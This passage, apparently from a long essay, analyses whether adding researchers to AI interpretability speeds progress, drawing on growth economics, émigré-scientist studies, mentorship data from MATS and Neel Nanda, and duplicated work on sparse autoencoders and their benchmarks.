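The result also depends heavily on whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute numbers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the study, objected that constant percentage growth is an odd baseline. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. Since the number of researchers rose only 18-fold, each researcher in 2014 added more than 160,000 times as many transistors per chip as each researcher in 1971. By this measure, research productivity rose enormously, although it collapsed when measured by percentage growth. An overview by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes this choice of metric as central to the dispute over the study.

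The choice of how to measure progress is even more open in interpretability. If people understand 0.01% of a top model, as Jacob Hilton estimated, then getting to 0.02% would double their understanding but add only 0.01 percentage points. An economist could conclude that the field is thriving or that it has barely started, depending on which measure they used.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that much of the decline comes instead from a fall in researchers' average aptitude. People who are especially good at research tend to become researchers even when there are few jobs, so as research expands, it draws in people with less aptitude for it. The average should stop falling once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. Bloom and colleagues had tried to allow for this effect by weighting researchers by pay, but Erdil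 and colleagues note that this may not be enough, because the marginal researcher can differ from the average one in ways that pay doesn't reflect.

It is hard to say whether this has happened in interpretability. The people who joined before the field offered jobs or prizes may have been unusually talented, or just unusually interested. Since then the field has become better known and better paid, so it can recruit from a much larger pool of machine-learning graduates. The average newcomer could easily be as able as the average early researcher but have fewer obvious discoveries left to make.

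Young fields may also go through a period of rising productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, before a long decline. They suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find at first and harder later. Early researchers may build tools that later researchers can use. Interpretability could still be at this stage, but two categories of cancer research are weak evidence for that.

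### Researchers with a fixed supply of compute

The standard equation leaves out equipment. For interpretability the main equipment is compute, and adding researchers may achieve little if they have to share the same number of processors. Economists often handle this by replacing $L$ with a combination of researchers and compute ($K$):

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

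Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab short of compute can make up for it with people, for example by having them design experiments more carefully. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole lab. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$.

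Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The formula then simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2}{1/K + 1/L}$$

If we choose units so that $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, $F$ also starts at 1. Doubling the number of researchers with the same compute raises $F$ to $2/(1 + 0.5)$, or 1.33. Ten times as many researchers raise it to $2/(1 + 0.1)$, or 1.82. Adding researchers alone can never double output, because $1/L$ never reaches zero and $F$ therefore stays below 2. Doubling both labour and compute would double output.

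Here is how the result changes with the elasticity, still with equal weights and fixed compute:

| $\sigma$ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | none |

The elasticity has little effect on how much output rises when the number of researchers doubles. It has almost no effect on the gain from a single extra researcher, because a 1% rise in the number of researchers raises output by about 0.5% in every row. The effect of small changes depends on the weight on labour. The elasticity becomes important when one input grows enormously and the other doesn't, as could happen if AI agents did the work of thousands of researchers.

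Duplicated work reduces the gain further. Raising $F$ to the power $\lambda$ to account for it lowers the 1.33 to 1.24 if $\lambda$ is 0.75, and to 1.15 if $\lambda$ is 0.5. A field that doubled its staff under these conditions would make only 15 to 24% more progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more compute, but $\sigma$ is also relevant to adding people. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

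Their method relies on prices. Over this period compute became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, and a company that can't should hardly respond. In symbols, with $w$ for wages and $r$ for the price of compute,

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \text{constant}$$

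In this version, the estimate of $\sigma$ is 2.58. If wages rose by 10% relative to the price of compute, companies would use about 28% more compute per employee. People and compute would be good substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not cap progress.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace the amount of research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because an experiment on a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. This gives an estimate of −0.10 for $\sigma$. In their economic model $\sigma$ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra people achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

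The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the data, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is the input, they were buying more of something that had become cheap, which suggests substitution. But if the input is large experiments, its price rose faster than wages, and companies would spend more on it anyway if they couldn't manage without it.

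The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff counts also include people who don't do research. The first version's estimate depends heavily on how they calculate compute prices. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make people and compute mild complements.

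Interpretability researchers usually study models that someone else has already trained, so they don't have to pay for a full training run each time they test an idea. This should make the second version less discouraging for them than for people who design new models. Still, four companies' overall spending is very weak evidence of what a probe or an SAE costs.

More recent work treats the question as unresolved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, compute for experiments and data among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute for experiments out of its model, but assumes that research consists of many different tasks that are complements. If so, adding people who can do only some of the tasks leaves the others as a bottleneck. A team that hires ten people to run experiments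 will not learn ten times as much if the same two people still have to check every result.

### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The models allow a wide range of answers, so evidence from fields that gained researchers is useful. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one group of researchers but not a similar group.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) studies one of the clearest cases. For decades, Soviet authorities opened mathematicians' foreign mail and restricted where they could publish. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, the Soviets published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had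 not chosen their subjects with future Soviet competition in mind.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, just over 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them went to the United States. The United States already had 29,392 active mathematicians, so the total rose by only about 1%. But the newcomers were concentrated in the subjects where Soviet mathematics was strong, and between 1992 and 2008 the average émigré published 20 more papers than the average American mathematician.

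Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet mathematics with those whose work did not. The first group became less productive after Soviet émigrés arrived. Its members became less likely to write a highly successful paper, and more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics rose much.

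This result is striking because the émigrés clearly brought useful knowledge. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet mathematician, helped him. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The émigrés also seem to have been good teachers, since their students published more than other students at the same institutions. Even this gain was smaller than the loss among students whose American advisers worked on Soviet-style subjects.

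The main explanation is that jobs and journal pages were limited. In the 1991–92 academic year, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired mathematics faculty, and unemployment among new American PhDs reached 12%. Comparisons between countries suggest that competition for journal space also mattered, because mathematicians could face it even where few émigrés settled.

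When jobs and journal pages are limited, the number of papers is also a poor measure of progress. If excellent mathematicians replace merely good ones, the number of papers may stay the same while mathematics advances faster. The fall in highly successful papers by Americans is harder to explain this way, unless the émigrés wrote similar papers instead. The study is good evidence that newcomers can displace people, but weaker evidence that they added nothing to knowledge.

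### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

An earlier migration had a much better result. After the Nazis took power in 1933, German universities dismissed their Jewish scientists, many of whom moved to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied chemistry in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013), where patents are a reasonable record of new ideas. Patents are a poor record of new ideas in physics because much of the work was secret, as Moser explained in *Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says* (2014).

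*German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study that compares patents by American inventors in the research fields of German-Jewish émigré chemists with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields and stayed high into the 1950s.

Because the émigrés might have gone into fields that were already growing in America, Moser and her colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, whether or not those chemists later came to America. American demand could not have influenced the dismissals, and the analysis again showed a substantial increase.

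Using the records of individual inventors, Moser and colleagues find that the émigrés mainly attracted new researchers to their fields and did not make the inventors already there more productive. If some of the new researchers would otherwise have worked in other parts of chemistry, American invention as a whole rose by less than the 31% suggests. We also can't calculate $\lambda$ from the study, because the number of researchers rose too, and 31% more patents could have come from 20% more researchers or from 50% more.

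### What happens when a field gets crowded

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014 to see how fields change as they publish more each year. This is a much broader sample than in natural experiments, which usually concern a few hundred people.

In larger fields, the ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and compared each ranking with the next year's, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The fitted similarity is 0.25 for subjects with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for subjects with 100,000. They also measured disruption, which is positive when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it built on. The share of papers with a positive score falls from 49% at 1,000 papers a year to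 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" suggests two reasons why large fields are slower to replace their most-cited papers. Readers who can't keep up with the literature tend to judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones, which gives authors an incentive to stay close to existing work. And when many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, and none of them gains a large enough following. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a successful paper typically took nine years to reach the top 0.1% by citations. In a field with 100,000, the few that got there took less than a year, which is too fast for readers to have found them gradually through other papers' references.

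The effect is much smaller in the supporting analysis. Large fields tend to be old, and age alone may give a field a stable list of classics. When Chu and Evans follow the same subject over time and allow for the calendar year, ten times as many papers raise the similarity between yearly rankings by only 0.09. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they compare this to the effect of about 15 years of ageing and acknowledge that they can't directly rule out ageing as the cause. On the same estimate, doubling a field's output would raise the similarity by about 0.03, which is too little to notice.

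A stable list of famous papers also doesn't prove that a field has stopped advancing. Chu and Evans point out that the most-cited article in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first since 1982, though the field has clearly advanced in that time.

Interpretability has a few hundred full-time researchers, which puts it much closer to the small end of this range, so sheer volume is unlikely to be its main problem. But a small field can also rely too heavily on a few admired papers, as interpretability did if Nick Cammarata is right about the car-and-cat neuron.

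### Which of these fields does interpretability resemble?

The two migration studies had different results, but in both, the newcomers did not make the established researchers in their subject more productive. In chemistry, their arrival led more people to take up the subject. In mathematics, there were few spare jobs, so some of the people already there had to leave.

Interpretability looks more like chemistry in this respect. Funding has grown, and companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire can create new posts whenever they think the work is worth paying for, so a newcomer there does not usually push someone else out. University posts and places at major conferences are scarcer, so academic researchers may be in a position closer to that of the mathematicians. Conditions at the companies could also change quickly. More than half of the 122 researchers in the 2025 count worked at Anthropic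 or Goodfire. If those two companies stopped hiring while fellowship programmes continued to train people, newcomers would start competing for a fixed number of jobs.

Interpretability's youth probably helps too. The cancer data suggest that productivity can rise in a field's early years, and new ideas are easier to notice in a small literature. But neither effect is established well enough to quantify.

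Limited compute could reduce the benefit of adding interpretability researchers. Most mathematicians need very little equipment, so a newly arrived mathematician could start work almost at once. An interpretability researcher needs processors and access to a model's internals. If these resources grow in step with the number of researchers, duplicated work is the main reason that doubling the staff wouldn't double progress. If the resources stay fixed, even researchers who never repeat each other's work will have to compete for them.

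The newcomers are also very different. The Soviet and German émigrés were trained scientists who brought methods and results that their American colleagues lacked. Reshetikhin could help Diaconis because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. Many people now entering interpretability are students and fellows, who learn the subject from the researchers already in it. They may go on to do excellent work, but at first they take up some of the most productive researchers' time.

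## How many newcomers can experienced researchers supervise?

A newcomer to interpretability can learn the mathematics, the programming and the standard tools from papers, tutorials and AI assistants. Research taste is much harder to learn this way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that this is because the feedback is slow. A programmer usually finds out within minutes or hours whether code works, but a researcher may need weeks to find out whether an experiment was well designed and months to find out whether the project was a good idea. Someone working alone makes only a few such decisions a year.

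Experienced researchers have made these decisions many times and can advise a newcomer on them in a short conversation. But their number is limited, and they have their own research to do.

### What a supervisor adds

A supervisor can help most at the start, when a newcomer chooses a question. Someone who has twelve weeks and picks a hopeless question will probably have nothing to show at the end.

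Supervisors also help newcomers abandon unpromising work in time. In Nanda's experience, exploration often takes up more than half of an interpretability project, and during that stage the researcher has no clear hypothesis to test. Newcomers may think they are failing, or spend weeks on a dead end because they don't yet know enough to recognize it. Nanda advises them to ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and to consider changing tools if they haven't.

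Finally, experienced researchers are better at spotting false results. Suppose a newcomer trains a probe to tell when a model is lying, and it is right 95% of the time on new examples. A supervisor who has seen similar results fail might ask whether the lies in the data are longer than the true statements. If they are, the probe may only be measuring length, and the newcomer has to balance the lengths and start again. The newcomer could have read about this problem, but a supervisor can notice it in this dataset.

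These decisions take Nanda so little time that he finds an hour and a half a week enough for two newcomers working together. He often doesn't read their code, though, and just hopes it isn't full of bugs. A supervisor this hands-off is better at catching a badly designed experiment than a programming error.

MATS is a programme that pairs people entering AI safety research with established researchers for a few months. Of its summer 2023 participants, 61% said at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. In the following cohort, only 38% called mentorship the most valuable part, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

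### Neel Nanda's scholars

Nanda does most of his mentoring through MATS, and had supervised about 50 people in four years by the time of the interview. Applicants first spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. According to DMANET's mailing-list announcement, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), about 32 applicants would get places on a five-week online programme in the summer 2026 round. Normally about eight go on to twelve weeks of full-time research. The proportion was similar in winter 2023–24, when 30 people started and 10 went on.

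The eight work in pairs. Each pair has its own project and weekly meeting with Nanda, so a cohort takes up six hours of his week. A new cohort arrives about every six months, but the previous cohort doesn't always leave. At the time of the interview he had about 16 scholars, which he called "kind of an issue".

Seven of the 50 were doing important work at leading AI companies, and several had government or regulatory jobs. Arthur Conmy, for example, runs DeepMind's applied interpretability team, and two others lead teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. These are impressive results for a few hours of supervision a week, but selection probably explains a good part of them. Nanda picks a group from a larger pool, then takes about a quarter of that group after seeing the results of a two-week research sprint. People who get through that might have done well with any supervisor. A fairer test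 would compare people who were narrowly accepted with people who were narrowly rejected, but nobody seems to have published one.

### What employers report

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Their organisations, which MATS chose based on its own knowledge of the field, included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. The main finding was that technical organisations don't have enough senior people to supervise junior ones. Even when there is money to hire, each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of people well.

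Employers respond by hiring mostly people who need very little supervision. They also rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they know, because they learn more from these than from publications or interviews. Hiring this way makes sense for each employer but is bad for the field, because junior researchers usually become independent by working under someone. If everyone hires only people who are already independent, fewer people will get the chance to become so.

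It is also hard to tell who can work independently. Some of Teichman's interviewees found that three months was often too short to distinguish people who can work alone from people who do well under close supervision. Applications are even less informative. In MATS's analysis of three cohorts, they explained between 8 and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. Scores on a programming test helped people get in but had almost no relation to those ratings.

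The interviews can't show how large the shortage is. Teichman describes the results as a synthesis of impressions, and they cover AI safety in general, not just interpretability. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to supervise more people but were constrained by internal limits on headcount. MATS has an interest in the subject, since it trains researchers and asks for donations. But it mostly trains junior people, so it would gain more from reporting a shortage of junior researchers. Interviewees instead expected demand for junior researchers to fall as AI agents take over more of their work.

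Some evidence also comes from interpretability itself. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important hires and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth.

Meanwhile, fellowships are producing many junior researchers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an April 2026 review of the evidence on hiring, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the 604 full-time staff McAleese counted at technical safety organisations. If those organisations grew by 21% in a year, the rate McAleese fitted, they would add about 130 posts. Even if the true number of new posts is three times as high, there will be at least five graduates for each post.

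The comparison is a little unfair, because many fellows are students who will go back to their degrees. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety, but it is unusually prestigious, and graduates of short or remote programmes probably do worse. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the people competing for these jobs have already passed one very selective process.

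Some of a good mentor's value may lie in helping people win that competition. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, which adds to what the field can do. Thirty said it had strengthened their résumé, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor, which mostly affects who gets the job.

### Are mentors really scarce?

MATS has had much less trouble finding mentors than the interviews might suggest. Here are the figures for four of its cohorts, which cover all of AI safety:

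| Cohort | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |

The first row comes from MATS's review of that summer. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, MATS received 87 applications from would-be mentors. They wanted 223 scholars in total, but MATS had only 80 places to offer. For the following summer, 115 people applied to be mentors.

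More people applied to MATS to mentor interpretability research than any other subject. MATS accepted only 7 of the 24, compared with about half of the applicants in other subjects, and assigned 18 scholars to those 7. It turned away the other 17, who had been willing to supervise interpretability research. This was at least partly deliberate, as more than half of the final presentations a year earlier had been about interpretability and MATS had decided to reduce the subject's share.

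People who are willing to supervise are not necessarily good at it. MATS asked 12 advisors to rate prospective mentors out of ten and generally accepted those who averaged at least 7. Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. A mentor gives a few hours a week for three months, while the programme takes care of housing, offices and pay. Someone who hires a junior researcher may be responsible for that person for years. There could easily be enough mentors for the fellowships but too few managers for the jobs that fellows want afterwards.

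Supervising someone for even a few hours a week leaves less time for research. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on another scholar would have taken time away from their own projects. A newcomer therefore adds less to the field than their own output, at least at first. Suppose an experienced researcher gets three times as much done in an hour as a newcomer and spends a tenth of the week supervising one. The field gains the newcomer's output but loses 30% of that amount from the supervisor, so the net gain is 70% of the newcomer's output. If the newcomer needs a third of the supervisor's week, the field gains nothing until the newcomer improves.

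### Evidence from university research groups

Universities have long trained researchers by apprenticeship, so there is much more data on how it works there. In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked British biologists how many people worked in their groups, and counted the papers that 398 of these groups published over five years. The number of papers rose with group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published only about 48% more.

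One might conclude that leaders of large groups were overloaded, but Cook and colleagues have a simpler explanation. A straight line fitted the data well, and letting it curve made no significant difference:

$$\text{papers in five years} \approx 10.1 + 1.9 \times \text{members other than the leader}$$

Each extra member was associated with about two more papers, in both large and small groups. Large groups published less per person because the leader's own ten or so papers were divided among more people. At these rates, one leader with ten people publishes about 29 papers, while two leaders with five people each publish about 39 in total. Newcomers don't seem to become less useful as a group grows, but doubling their number without adding leaders won't double the output.

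This is only a correlation, and successful leaders probably attract more people. Group size explained less than 20% of the variation in the number of papers. Other studies have found conflicting patterns. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a review, includes twelve studies that each estimated one overall relationship between research team size and output. Three found diminishing returns to size, three found increasing returns, three found constant returns, two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear.

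*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens to the trainees, which the evidence above does not show. It combined records of who trained whom with publication data for 309,654 chemists, physicists and neuroscientists. The study defined the size of a trainee's group as the number of people the same mentor trained within five years before or after, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest. It counted trainees as having survived in academia if they went on to train at least one other person within 25 years.

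In the 1990s, trainees from large groups were 30 to 40% less likely to stay in academia than those from small groups. The gap could be even wider in particular years. In physics in 1990, 61% of trainees from small groups stayed, compared with 33% of those from large groups, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. Among those who stayed, trainees from large groups tended to have more citations and more trainees of their own.

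Roberta Sinatra, a co-author of the study, suggests in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that trainees in large groups have to compete for their mentor's attention. The data fit this. In large groups, the trainees who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. The gap in survival also remained when Xing and colleagues compared trainees with similar early publications and similar mentors. But mentors may write more papers with trainees they already consider promising, and some of the people counted as dropouts will have had good research careers in industry.

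Survival in this study means becoming a mentor, so it is a useful measure for a field that needs more mentors. Large groups can produce more mentors than small ones despite their lower survival rate. At the 1990 rates for physics, a group of 4 would produce about 2.4 future mentors, while a group of 12 would produce about 4 and lose the other 8.

A mentor's effect on students may also change over their career. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. When a mentor trained at least ten students, those from the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more people than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. Students whose mentors trained only one or two people did best, training 37% more than expected.

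Mentors may have less time for each student later in their careers, or ambitious students may prefer mentors who are still establishing themselves. Most mentors in interpretability are near the start of their careers (Nanda was 26 at the time of his interview), so if the same pattern holds, now is a good time to learn from them. But the pattern comes from mathematicians who graduated before 1960, so it is weak evidence for a forecast about interpretability.

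### When trainees become mentors

A shortage of supervisors should be temporary if trainees become supervisors, and some interpretability trainees already have. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* lists Arthur Conmy, who trained under Nanda, among the MATS mentors. Jesse Hoogland went through MATS and was a mentor there by winter 2023–24. He now works at Timaeus, which MATS alumni co-founded.

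A simple model shows how quickly this could work. Suppose each mentor takes on four trainees a year, one trainee in ten becomes a mentor three years later, and no mentor ever leaves. If $M_t$ is the number of mentors in year $t$, then

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + 0.1 \times 4 \times M_{t-3}$$

If the number of mentors grows by the same factor $g$ every year, this becomes $g^3 = g^2 + 0.4$, which gives a $g$ of about 1.25, or growth of about 25% a year. At that rate, 100 mentors would become about 310 after five years and 960 after ten.

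This is fast, but fellowships can expand much faster. If the number of trainees grows by more than 25% a year, each mentor has to take on more of them. As long as one trainee in ten still becomes a mentor, the number per mentor eventually settles at $g^2(g-1)/0.1$, where $g$ is now the yearly growth factor for trainees. The last column below shows how much time each one gets if trainees stay for a year and a mentor has six hours a week for all of them, as Nanda does for a cohort:

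| Growth in trainees per year | Trainees per mentor | Time for each per week |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 90 minutes |
| 50% | 11 | 32 minutes |
| 100% | 40 | 9 minutes |

With nine minutes of supervision a week, far fewer than one in ten trainees would probably become mentors, and the shortage would get worse. Suppose that going from four trainees per mentor to eight halves the share who become mentors, from 10% to 5%. The number of mentors would still grow by 25% a year, so the field would train twice as many people without gaining more mentors than it would with four trainees each.

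The 25% growth rate assumes that one trainee in ten becomes a mentor. If one in five did, the number of mentors would grow by about 40% a year, and if one in twenty did, by about 15%. If a tenth of mentors left every year, growth would fall from 25% to between 18 and 19%. The one-in-ten assumption roughly matches the little evidence available. Around 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation, and at least three of Nanda's 50 scholars, or 6%, lead research teams. Most of the 50 have had only a few years to become team leads.

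MATS grew from 15 mentors to about 100 in three years, almost 90% a year, which is much faster than is possible in the model. Its own trainees can't account for most of that growth. Many of the other new mentors were probably established researchers who hadn't mentored for MATS before. Interpretability can also recruit supervisors from the rest of machine learning, where many people already know how to run a research project. For now, this makes the shortage of supervisors less serious than in the model, but the number of established researchers is limited.

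### Managers and peers

Some of a supervisor's work doesn't require expertise in interpretability. MATS gives each fellow a research manager as well as a mentor, and a good manager can notice that a project has stalled without knowing how to fix the experiment. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median fellow reported getting 10% more done and gaining 10 productive hours because of research management. The median mentor also reported getting 10% more done, and gaining 4 hours. These gains are fairly small, and they are self-reported, without a comparison group.

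*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly scarce among senior staff, but notes that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. This should make the shortage easier to fix, since other fields have plenty of experienced managers, whereas training someone to have good research taste takes a long time.

Newcomers can also get help from people only slightly ahead of them. Nanda recommends asking people who joined his team in the last six months, since they will have more free time than he does and can often give good advice. If trainees could become mentors after one year instead of three, the number of mentors in the model would grow by 40% a year instead of 25%. The Copenhagen research group NERDS, some of whose members co-wrote the study on group size, uses a similar approach. It is fairly big but has several mentors, none of whom is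 too busy.

Peers help too. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 63% of alumni had met a research collaborator through the programme. Nanda supervises newcomers in pairs, which halves the number of meetings he has to hold and lets them check each other's code, which he mostly doesn't do. But neither is likely to have his research taste. They may both like the same unpromising idea, and neither may know that another pair is already working on it.

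## Do newcomers repeat the same easy projects?

Newcomers can duplicate each other's work without knowing it, as when two of them spend the same three months on the same question. But people use the word "duplication" for several different things, and some of them are useful.

Sometimes two teams happen to work on the same question at the same time. According to *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), for example, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, concurrently with Trenton Bricken and colleagues. Researchers also produce small variants of one method, each slightly better than the last by some measure. Others rediscover an old result because they haven't read the earlier work. Some repeat a published experiment on purpose to check whether the result holds up.

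When two teams do the same project at the same time, the field spends the effort of one extra project and gets two independent results. A new variant is useful if it improves a meaningful measure. Rediscovery is usually a waste, but it is the easiest kind of repetition to prevent, because researchers only have to read the older work. Most sciences would benefit from more deliberate replication. A count of similar papers that combined all four kinds would be a poor measure of how much effort the field wastes.

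### Choosing from 200 problems

In 2022 Neel Nanda drew up a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, mainly for people new to the field. Suppose $n$ newcomers each pick one at random, without checking what anyone else has picked. The chance that a particular person misses a particular problem is 199/200, so the number of problems that at least one person picks is on average

$$200 \times \left(1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{n}\right)$$

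With 100 people this comes to about 79 problems, and with 400 people to about 173. Four times as many people cover only 2.2 times as many problems, which is equivalent to a duplication parameter ($\lambda$) of about 0.57. The 101st person has a 61% chance of picking a problem that nobody else has picked, but the 401st has a 13% chance.

Real newcomers don't choose at random, because some topics are much more popular than others. The last column below assumes that half of them choose among the 20 most popular problems and the other half among the remaining 180:

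| People | Problems covered with perfect coordination | Random choice | Half choose among 20 popular problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 79 | 62 |
| 400 | 200 | 173 | 141 |

With 400 people and a crowd of this kind, about ten people work on each popular problem while 59 other problems get nobody.

Coordination can take little effort. A volunteer turned Nanda's list into a shared spreadsheet where people could write down which problem they were working on and look for collaborators. If everyone used such a spreadsheet, 400 people could work on all 200 problems, with two people on each.

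The calculation exaggerates the waste in one way, because it counts a problem as finished once one person has picked it. It also assumes the list is fixed, but research keeps producing new problems. By July 2024 Nanda no longer recommended the list, partly because it didn't mention SAEs, which had become one of the field's most active topics.

### The rush into sparse autoencoders

The first SAEs for language models found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms in small models, and many people wanted to build on them. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, describes a flurry of follow-up work and cites eleven examples from 2024 alone. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in a progress update that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic research on them.

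Many researchers changed one part of the design. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising feature activity. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) lists ten such variants. Most of their designers were trying to make the reconstruction more accurate.

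Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this made SAEs more useful by training over 200 of them, covering seven designs, and scoring them on eight measures. SAEs that were better at reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. They were slightly worse at reconstruction, so researchers who compared designs by reconstruction alone could easily have rejected them.

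David Chanin, who helped create the benchmark, later audited it and found problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that two of the measures can fall as an SAE is trained for longer, as if training made it worse. Both are among the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had come first. Chanin also trained four similar variants three times each, from different random starts. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant came first with each random start. Researchers could therefore publish a long series of SAEs that score higher on the benchmark without being any better.

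Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a harsher test. They held part of each SAE at or near random values so that it couldn't properly learn features from the model. These SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones. They scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe their features, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 on detecting known concepts, against 0.72. On editing facts stored in the model, they scored slightly higher, 0.73 against 0.72. These scores therefore can't establish that normal SAEs find meaningful features, though they may.

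### Testing SAEs on practical tasks

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more practical test, in which they tried to detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe that relies on a few of them should respond to harmful intent and not to irrelevant details of wording. It should then work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which uses all of the model's activations at a given layer.

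The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that the training data didn't include. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as requests to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

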